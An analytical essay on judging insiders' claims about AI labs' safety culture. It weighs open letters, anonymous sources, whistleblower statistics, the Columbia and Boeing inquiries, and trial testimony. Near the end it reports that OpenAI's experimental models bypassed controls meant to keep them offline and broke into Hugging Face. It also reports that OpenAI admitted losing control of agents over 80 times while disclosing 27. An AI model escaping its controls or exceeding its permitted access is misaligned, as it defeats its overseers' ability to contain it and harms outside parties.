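Outsiders often don't know whether any of the witnesses is reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), showed that agreement between witnesses can help with this too. In their basic model, a reliable witness reports the truth, while an unreliable one makes a given claim with some fixed probability, whether or not it is true. If the claim starts with probability *h*, each witness is reliable with probability *r*, and an unreliable witness would make the claim with probability *a*, then after two independent witnesses have both made it:

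chance that the claim is true = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*)² ÷ [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*)² + (1 − *h*)((1 − *r*)*a*)²]

Suppose two witnesses each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and both say that a manager approved a launch before the testers had filed their results. An outsider gave this a 5% chance beforehand, and an unreliable witness would make this claim 5% of the time. After both reports, the claim has a 96% chance of being true, and the chance that each witness is reliable has risen from 50% to 91%.

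Now suppose they both say only that managers care more about launches than safety. With *h* and *a* each at 50%, the claim's probability rises to 90%, but each witness's chance of being reliable rises only to 60%. This is because two unreliable people are much more likely to make the same vague complaint than to invent the same odd detail.

Agreement between insiders adds evidence only if they haven't discussed the event with each other or learned about it from the same source. Two people who heard about a launch from the same colleague could agree on even an unusual detail. Outsiders should give more weight to two people who describe the same event in different words, and with different details, than to two who use the same phrase.

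### What links insiders' errors

People on the same team have the same manager and see the same launches. If two of them describe a meeting the same way, it is less likely that either is lying or has misremembered it. But they may both be wrong to assume that other teams work like theirs.

A former OpenAI employee and a former Anthropic employee aren't necessarily separate sources, because many people who work on AI safety know each other socially, including people at rival labs. Friends pass stories around, and after a few months someone may forget which events she saw and which she only heard about.

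Beliefs about AI risk affect some claims more than others. Ten people who already thought advanced AI would probably end in disaster could all misread an ordinary rushed launch as recklessness. They are much less likely to all be wrong about whether the tests took one week or six.

Journalists can unintentionally collect accounts that aren't independent. A reporter who asks each source whom to call next may reach only one circle of friends. If she then asks them all whether they have heard a particular story, several may say yes because they heard it from the same person.

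A lab's defenders also have links to one another. They may own the same shares and have attended the same reassuring staff meeting. Any joint letter, including the one by researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, should initially count as one account, because the signers agreed on the wording.

### Thirteen signers and one specific complaint

The June 2024 open letter known as Right to Warn had thirteen signers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI #8* reprints it. The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who disclose confidential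 information after other channels have failed.

The journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic but thought the charges lacked specifics. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he noted that the only specific complaint from Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail.

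Contracts could have kept the signers from saying more, but someone with damning secrets and someone with none could have signed the same letter, so outsiders can't tell which kind of signer they are dealing with. Contracts also don't answer Newton's criticism that people who sign such letters have little to say about what safe development would look like in practice, since no contract prevented them from describing that. The one specific complaint held up rather well, though, since Microsoft later confirmed the GPT-4 tests in India.

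Most of the letter isn't testimony about any lab's safety culture. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, said he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed because he wanted employees everywhere to have the right to speak. It would be a mistake to count him as a witness against a lab, and outsiders can't tell how many others signed for the same reason.

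The letter is better evidence that employees feared retaliation. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones, while Nanda signed by name. Four people are a tiny sample, but we would expect this if OpenAI's staff were more worried about retaliation than he was.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that staff had always been free to discuss AI's dangers in public, as long as they kept confidential information private. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff could disclose whatever they felt morally obliged to. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch. They worked at different companies, so they could both be right about their own. If Achiam is right about OpenAI, fewer employees there would learn of things worth disclosing if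 staff had a broad right to disclose.

### What 1,300 lab employees endorsed

In July 2026, employees of rival labs signed a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave two main reasons. AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. And competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

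The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no claim about how carefully any particular lab behaves. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list on the day it came out (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Willison reports 1,324 signers by 2 August.

Signing the letter *Pacing the Frontier* carried little risk. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it, and Amodei signed it himself. Some employees may have signed because their colleagues did. When about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against the company's board in November 2023, Aschenbrenner refused, and he later said there had been pressure to sign. Colleagues' influence is a weaker explanation for the 267 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, since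 nobody would have given them credit for it.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. He thought the agreement between bitter rivals was a warning that people should take seriously. But the rivals' interests aren't opposed on this question, because a rule that slows everyone down lets each company keep its place in the race and might help the current leaders stay ahead. One signer from OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

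The signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Achiam, who had called the 2024 letter a serious error, signed this one while hoping the tools would not be excessive.

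Outsiders can't treat the number of signatories as a vote on a lab's safety culture. Coxon signed alongside Amodei, then resigned six weeks later and said that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. Robinson and Saachi Jain both signed as OpenAI employees, and Robinson criticised Jain's department in October.

Some of the 70 comments that signers had posted by the first evening are more useful. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". He added that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, so he wasn't making the most alarming case he could. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety across the industry gets well-intentioned but momentary attention before everyone returns to the race. These comments are about practice, and both writers published them under their own names while working at a lab. But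 neither gave an example, and we can't infer from two comments what Anthropic's other 531 signers have seen.

The list also shows how easily outsiders can count the same people twice. Fortune (2026) called Coxon's resignation at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023, but such events can involve the same people. Coxon, Robinson, Leike and Markov all signed the July letter, as did three of the seven named signers of Right to Warn (Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler). Anyone who counts the letter as well as these people's earlier or later statements is counting them twice.

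### More than two dozen unnamed sources

In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Unless Axios misdescribed its reporting, she spoke to a lot of people, so one disgruntled employee can't have invented the whole story. The company statements she quotes don't deny that the debates are happening. Some people have also said similar things under their own names. In September, Hubinger publicly shared Amodei's line that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

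Readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company. Mills attributes part of the report to sources "inside and outside those companies", so some may know about the debates only from friends. Readers also can't tell whether the sources share a team or whether one introduced her to the next. Mills doesn't say how many sources support each claim, so "sources said" might mean twenty people in one sentence and two in another.

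The combined weight of several accounts depends heavily on whether the sources are independent. Suppose 25 sources each have a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they were all independent, the combined ratio would be about 25,000. If they belonged to three groups of friends, each group repeating one story, it would be about 3.4. The article doesn't give readers enough information to choose between these figures, though 25,000 isn't believable for any group of people who work at two companies and were willing to talk to the same reporter.

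Two dozen people are not a random sample of staff, so their accounts can't establish what "many employees" believe. They are better evidence that serious people inside the labs hold this view and argue about it. The fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a forecast rather than an observation, however many people share it.

Reporters could fix some of this without exposing anyone by saying how many sources work at each company, how many saw the events themselves, and whether any reached the reporter without another source's help. "Six people on at least three teams, interviewed separately" would be more useful to a careful reader than "more than two dozen".

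### A thousand people judging the same public record

A week before the Axios report, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

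Most of these people have never worked at Anthropic and have no first-hand knowledge of how it makes decisions. The case against the company rests on two facts that anyone can look up, and a thousand signatures don't make either more certain. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it first, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The signatures are still evidence of how informed people judge those facts. Pearl's judgment is worth having, and he could notice a contradiction between Anthropic's warnings and its plans without having worked there. But the signers responded to a text someone else wrote, and people who read it and disagreed had no list to sign. Asking a random sample of experts would be a better way to learn what they think.

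The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, but the two groups could easily mean different things by signing. A safety researcher may think that Anthropic is too reckless, while an accelerationist may mainly dislike a company that preaches caution to its competitors. Signing the same sentence doesn't mean that these opponents agree about what happens inside the company.

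### When people with opposed interests agree

Agreement is most convincing when the people who agree would benefit from saying different things. Suppose the claim is that a lab has no working plan for controlling its future systems. A critic would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, a ratio of about 2.7. A current employee with shares would say so 20% of the time if it were true and only 2% if it were false, a ratio of 10. The employee's statement is stronger evidence because hostility to the company might explain the critic's statement but not the employee's. Together, the two statements multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 27, compared with about 7 for statements from two independent critics.

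Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is the best recent example. Mills reported that he had given up his Anthropic equity but still owned equity in OpenAI. This gave him a small financial reason to criticise Anthropic, though he criticised both companies. Two current employees, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then replied publicly while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity.

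Nolan (2026) quotes all three in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and comparing their statements shows how much of Coxon's account his colleagues supported.

| Claim | What Hubinger and Marks said |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Both confirmed it |
| Nobody yet has a reliable way to control superintelligent AI | Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for this yet, and Marks said researchers could only "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour |
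| Labs continue because they distrust their competitors | Marks confirmed it and added commercial pressure |
| OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake | Neither confirmed it |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Neither confirmed it, and Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best" |

When Hubinger said "Jacob is correct here", he was probably agreeing only with Coxon's words about what AI developers "earnestly believe", which he went on to repeat. Even on that point, Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, while Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% within the next ten years. Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). paddo noted that colleagues called Coxon's thread "broadly accurate", but such general praise doesn't confirm any particular sentence in it.

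The replies are excellent evidence about what people at Anthropic believe. Marks, who was well placed to notice, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The replies are weaker evidence that the danger is real. All three men worked at a company that attracts people with these worries and had signed the July letter, so they could share the same mistake. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers provides a partial check from outside the company. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

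Admitting that there was no plan was probably harder than admitting to fear. Anthropic has talked about catastrophic risk for years, and its chief executive agreed with most of what Coxon said, so an employee who repeats the warning isn't defying anyone. It is less comfortable to tell future shareholders that the company is not clearly on track to solve its central technical problem. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic had no complete plan in September 2026.

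That doesn't show that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Coxon thought its efforts were genuine, but he argued that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger could accept every fact in the thread and still reject that conclusion, and ten more employees confirming the same facts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

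## How often have employees who spoke out been right in other industries?

The likelihood ratios so far have been illustrative. There is no good general figure for how often insiders turn out to be right, even in industries that have dealt with whistleblowers for much longer than AI labs have. Economists have mostly studied corporate fraud, and usually start from companies that regulators or lawyers had already caught. Regulators and hotline providers report that investigators confirm between about a fifth and a half of complaints overall.

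### What the fraud studies found

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against smaller companies, as well as dismissed cases and settlements under $3 million, which tend to be frivolous. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each fraud. Outsiders or employees exposed 152 of them, and the companies' own managers and directors exposed the rest. Employees exposed 17% of the 152, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

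Dyck and his co-authors credit each scandal only to the person or organisation that started it. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The 17% therefore understates how often an employee spoke up at some stage.

In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the named employees, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The first percentage is based on only about 26 cases and the second on about 14, and the second also relies on the employees' word.

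Some employees also stood to make money by speaking out. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and those in this sample who succeeded collected $46.7 million on average. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% elsewhere. In an earlier version of the study, Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. This is a reason not to dismiss a critic of an AI lab just because she might profit from speaking.

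*Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) studied companies whose employees had accused them of financial misconduct. When an allegation became public, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% over five days, relative to the market. For allegations of manipulated earnings, the average fall was 7.3%. The accused companies later restated their accounts more often and faced more shareholder lawsuits than similar companies that nobody had accused. A falling share price shows only that investors were worried, since they might expect an expensive lawsuit even if the allegation is false. Restatements are better evidence, because a company that corrects its accounts is admitting that they were wrong. So the accusations were informative, but we can't tell from a higher rate of restatements what share of the accusers were right.

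*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases over misleading financial accounts that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't. The researchers identified the whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints that employees filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2010. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), companies paid $30.5 million when a whistleblower was involved and $8.7 million when none was. Prison sentences averaged 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without.

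The researchers urged caution about these amounts because a few enormous cases distort them. They also couldn't tell whether investigators had used the employees' information. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the employee complained only after the investigation had begun. Someone who comes forward at that point already knows that the authorities suspect something, so she is less likely to be wrong than someone who speaks first.

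### Frauds with a whistleblower and whistleblowers who are right

Call and colleagues say they did not examine allegations that led to no enforcement action. Dyck, Morse and Zingales didn't look for mistaken accusers either, because their sample included only cases where they thought something had gone badly wrong. Studies like these can measure how many frauds had a whistleblower, but not how many whistleblowers are right, which is what outsiders need to know when they hear an accusation.

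Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies are fraudulent and that, to match the 17%, employees accuse 17 of those 100. The number of honest companies that employees accuse is invented.

| | An employee alleges fraud | No employee does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| No fraud | 51 | 849 | 900 |

The top row shows that 17% of the frauds had a whistleblower. The first column shows that 17 of the 68 whistleblowers, or 25%, were right. A study that starts from frauds has data only for the top row. Its figure would be 17% whether employees had accused three honest companies or 153, but the share of whistleblowers who were right would be 85% in the first case and 10% in the second.

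With the invented figure of 51, an accusation is three times as probable at a fraudulent company as at an honest one (17% against 5.7%). This is the same ratio used earlier for a harsh resignation statement, and it raises an outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%. Estimating the ratio for AI labs would require knowing how often people make such statements about labs with a good safety culture, and nobody has a list of those labs.

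### Complaints that somebody investigated

Regulators and employers who investigate every complaint they receive can count how many are substantiated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for power stations and for other users of radioactive material, such as fuel plants and hospitals. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* says that over five years the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about materials. These rates only approximate how often employees were right, because companies also report suspected wrongdoing by their own staff. In 2024, companies supplied 48% of the wrongdoing concerns.

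Most internal complaints never reach a regulator. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million internal complaints that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells the software that runs many company hotlines. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations to be at least partly correct. The middle half of organisations ranged from 28% to 62%.

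The 44% rate excludes complaints that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose they close 30 of 100 complaints for that reason and confirm 31 of the other 70. The reported rate would be 44%, even though they confirmed only 31% of all complaints. Employers also decide for themselves whether complaints about their own organizations are confirmed.

The rates for different kinds of complaint are more useful than the average:

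| Subject of the complaint | Share substantiated |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Incivility at work | 48% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Investigators uphold complaints most often when they can inspect a machine or an expense claim, and least often when they have to decide why a manager did something. The low figure for retaliation may mean that many of these complaints are mistaken, but a company also has an interest in finding that it didn't punish anyone for speaking up. The same pattern probably holds at AI labs, where claims about events are also easier to check than claims about motives.

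Investigators also confirmed a larger share of named complaints (50%) than anonymous ones (34%). Anonymous people may be more careless, or investigators may find it harder to confirm a story when they can't ask follow-up questions. Only 31% of anonymous complainants at the median organisation returned to the system after filing. An anonymous account of an AI lab deserves somewhat less weight for both reasons, unless a reporter has questioned the source.

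An unsubstantiated complaint isn't necessarily false. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, first gave the SEC his evidence against the fund manager Bernard Madoff in May 2000. He reported his concerns five times, but the fraud didn't collapse until December 2008. Anyone auditing the SEC's files in 2007 would have counted his complaints as unsubstantiated.

OSHA's whistleblower statistics don't measure how often employees were right, because OSHA rules on whether the employer retaliated. Between 2006 and 2016, it dismissed 66% of complaints under the main American law against accounting fraud, and only 20% ended well for the employee. An employee can be right about the fraud and still fail to prove that she lost her job for reporting it.

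A substantiation rate is the probability that a complaint is substantiated, so it already accounts for the fact that someone complained. An outsider who starts from NAVEX's 44% and then triples the odds because an employee has complained counts the complaint twice. She should adjust the 44% only for what sets this complaint apart from an ordinary one, such as a detailed account or an obvious grudge.

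### Does a large number of complaints mean a bad company?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using NAVEX's data. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch had summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which reported that a company whose system was used one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

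The study suggests that companies with more internal reports get sued less because the reports help managers fix problems before they become expensive. The reports might also just be a sign of good management, since a well-run company both encourages complaints and gets sued less. In either case, a leak showing that an AI lab's staff had filed hundreds of internal safety concerns wouldn't by itself be bad news. But only 8.1% of the reports in the study were about workplace safety, and more than half were about personnel matters such as harassment.

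The NRC looks for power stations where unusually many workers bring it their concerns, because those workers may be afraid to go to their managers. In 2024 this led it to look more closely at two sites. At one, the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, it substantiated allegations of a "chilled work environment" in the operations department, which means that several people or groups believed managers were discouraging safety concerns. This is the closest thing in the official figures to a confirmed complaint about safety culture. The NRC could confirm it because it had a written definition of a chilled work environment and the authority to investigate the plant.

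### Three allegations that inquiries tested

Film of the space shuttle Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003 showed a piece of insulating foam striking the left wing. Over the next few days NASA engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers never got the pictures and decided the foam was no danger to the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

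The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August, less than seven months after the accident. It drew on more than 30,000 documents, over 200 formal interviews, the wreckage and data from a recorder that searchers found in Texas. Investigators also fired a piece of foam at a panel from a shuttle's wing at roughly the speed of the original impact, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres wide. The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

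The engineers said they couldn't tell how bad the damage to Columbia was without pictures, though they didn't predict the disaster. They were right that the managers couldn't tell either. They would have been right even if Columbia had landed safely, but then no board would have been set up to establish it. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and those shuttles had all returned, which made the managers' confidence look reasonable.

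Boeing's critics waited much longer. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing kept the line running. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture in December 2020. The panel started work in early 2023 and reported in February 2024, more than five and a half years after Pierson's warning.

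The panel read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed more than 250 people and studied the company's staff surveys. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and wrote that the evidence did not show a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. These findings broadly support the people who had said that Boeing's assurances didn't match life at the company. They don't settle everything those people said, because Congress hadn't asked the panel to investigate particular complaints or crashes. Pierson, for example, believed production faults had contributed to the crashes. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on electrical faults dating from production, but their American counterparts rejected this and thought a bird had hit a sensor.

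Insiders can also be badly wrong about the part of the story that gets the most attention. In September 2020 a nurse at an immigration detention centre in Georgia alleged that a gynaecologist was performing hysterectomies on an alarming number of detained women. News reports of mass hysterectomies followed. A US Senate subcommittee investigated for 18 months and reported in November 2022 that medical records showed two hysterectomies, both apparently necessary.

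The subcommittee also found that the doctor appeared to have subjected women to other kinds of procedures that were excessive and often unnecessary. The nurse was wrong about the hysterectomies but apparently right that there was a problem. NAVEX's method counts partly correct reports as substantiated, so it could have counted this one, while someone who checked only the famous claim about hysterectomies would have judged the report false.

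### Which claims about AI labs resemble these cases?

Fraud has a legal definition, and it usually leaves false entries in a company's accounts. There is no agreed standard for an adequate safety culture, and an inadequate one often produces no visible failure. A lab could take reckless risks for years without causing a disaster, and a careful lab could still have an accident. The studies of fraud are therefore of some use in judging a few of the claims insiders make about AI labs, but of very little use for the rest.

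| Claim about a lab | Closest case | How well the comparison works |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | A hotline report of a broken rule | Well, because the board either approved the test or didn't |
| A lab misled its investors about safety tests | Accounting fraud | Well, if the test records survive |
| Executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing | Columbia | Partly, because emails can show what managers knew, but without an accident people will dispute whether the warnings mattered |
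| A lab fired someone for raising concerns | A retaliation complaint | Partly, because the dismissal is easy to confirm and the reason isn't |
| Safety comes second to products | The Boeing panel | Poorly, because no panel has comparable access or an accepted yardstick |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | None | Not at all |

For the first two kinds of claim, a starting estimate of 20% to 50% is defensible if an outsider knows only that an employee has complained. A public allegation about an AI lab usually comes with more information. The estimate should start higher for a critic who gives dates, names the rule and risks her career than for an anonymous hotline caller, though none of these studies measures how much higher. Employees also come across the evidence in their normal work, an advantage that Dyck and his co-authors found in fraud cases. That advantage helps Robinson much more when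 he describes the launches he worked on than when he argues that OpenAI needs the methods of the nuclear industry.

Aviation regulators publish requirements for managing safety, so the Boeing panel could compare the company with them. AI labs mostly write their own safety frameworks. Investigators could test an insider's claim that a lab broke its framework, but if she says the framework is too weak, they would first have to agree on what a good one requires.

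Delays also matter more for AI labs. If a panel took as long to report on a lab as one took to report on Boeing, the lab would have replaced its models many times, and most of its staff might have joined after the events in question. A finding that the culture was poor five years earlier would vindicate the critics but be of limited use in deciding whether to trust the lab now.

Two of the best-known specific allegations about OpenAI, concerning the terms of its exit agreements and the GPT-4 tests in India, have held up. They don't show that its critics are nearly always right, because documents or a company's admission could settle both, and false allegations that nobody could check would not appear on a list of confirmed ones. The two cases make the next specific, checkable allegation about OpenAI somewhat more credible, but they add little to the credibility of a general complaint about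 its priorities.

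## Which documents can outsiders obtain, and what have they settled?

The argument over OpenAI's exit terms ended because outsiders could read the clauses. Few arguments about safety culture are settled this way, because companies write nearly all the relevant documents and keep most of them private. Outsiders see the rest only when someone chooses to release them or a law requires it, so it helps to know who chose to release a document.

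| Document | Who decides what outsiders see | What it can test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked papers | The leaker and the journalist | Whether a rule, threat or warning existed | The leaker may leave out the reply, or mistake a draft for a policy |
| Court complaint | The side that is suing | Which specific facts that side will allege | Readers take allegations for findings |
| Sworn testimony and exhibits | Lawyers for both sides, and the judge | What named people did and knew | Lawyers ask only the questions that help their clients |
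| Safety framework | The company | Whether its promises have changed | Its practice may not match its promises |
| Safety report on a new model | The company | Which tests it ran before launch | It picks the tests and the results |
| Incident report to a regulator | The company, then the regulator | When a failure happened and what the company did | Narrow definitions exclude most failures |
| Share prospectus | The company and its lawyers | Whether investors and the public hear the same story | Long lists of possible risks hide the real ones |

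### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor of xAI.

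Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony that bears most directly on safety practice. She said under oath that Sam Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A single message from the company's lawyers could confirm or refute her account. Murati also had a competing interest, because she had since founded Thinking Machines, which competes with OpenAI for researchers.

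Outsiders can't tell from her statement whether the model ended up skipping the review, or whether Altman had simply misunderstood his lawyers. The reporter Keach Hagey had published the same story a year earlier, but it may also have come from Murati, so it isn't necessarily a second source.

This problem is worse with Sutskever's evidence. In the autumn of 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Two years later, in a deposition for Musk's case, he said that most of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati and that he had accepted some of her accounts without checking them with the people involved. Anyone who treats the memo, Murati's testimony and the directors' decision to dismiss Altman as three separate pieces of evidence may be counting Murati's account three times. By the time of the deposition Sutskever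 had founded a rival lab, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which gave him a reason not to damage it.

Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* covers her testimony that OpenAI had shifted its attention towards products. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That concession hurt the side that had called her, so it is probably sincere, but she had never worked at xAI. She is also not a new critic, since she was one of the twelve former employees who filed the court brief in 2025.

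The same day, the jury heard from a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and had an obvious interest in justifying that vote. TechCrunch reports that the GPT-4 test in India was one of the red flags that led to the vote. This suggests that the directors took the skipped review seriously in 2023, well before it became useful to Musk.

News reports of testimony can also be wrong. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government reports that she said this about Musk. The Khaleej Times version is far more plausible, because Musk had left OpenAI's board years before she became chief technology officer. Anyone relying on a particular sentence should look for the transcript.

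The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI was careful. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* quotes the judge telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." A juror could have believed everything Murati said about the safety board and still sided with OpenAI.

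### What California alleges, and what it has seen

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

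Nobody disputes the break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. California says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. This supports Robinson's claim that nobody at OpenAI had known.

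Other allegations rest on what OpenAI told investigators in private. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. The attack on Hugging Face would count, but so might an agent opening one forbidden web page. As with internal complaints, a high count may partly reflect good record-keeping, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI didn't disclose two-thirds of the incidents. It might have had security reasons for withholding some of them, and it could say so without describing the weaknesses.

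The allegation about culture has the least evidence supporting it so far. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", which legally means it thinks they are true but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Unless employees have supplied more, investigators have seen hardly any of the internal documents that would show how managers behaved.

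The complaint's introduction quotes a warning from current and former employees but cites no internal email or memo about the culture. An outsider who treats the lawsuit as independent confirmation of what insiders say could therefore be counting the same insiders' claims twice. Exhibits would give outsiders separate evidence. For example, if the state files a message in which a manager dismisses an alert, they can read it themselves instead of relying on the state's description.

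OpenAI has responded in the press through its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. The statement doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27. Similar incidents at other labs would make the break-in weaker evidence that OpenAI is worse than they are, but wouldn't show that OpenAI was careful.

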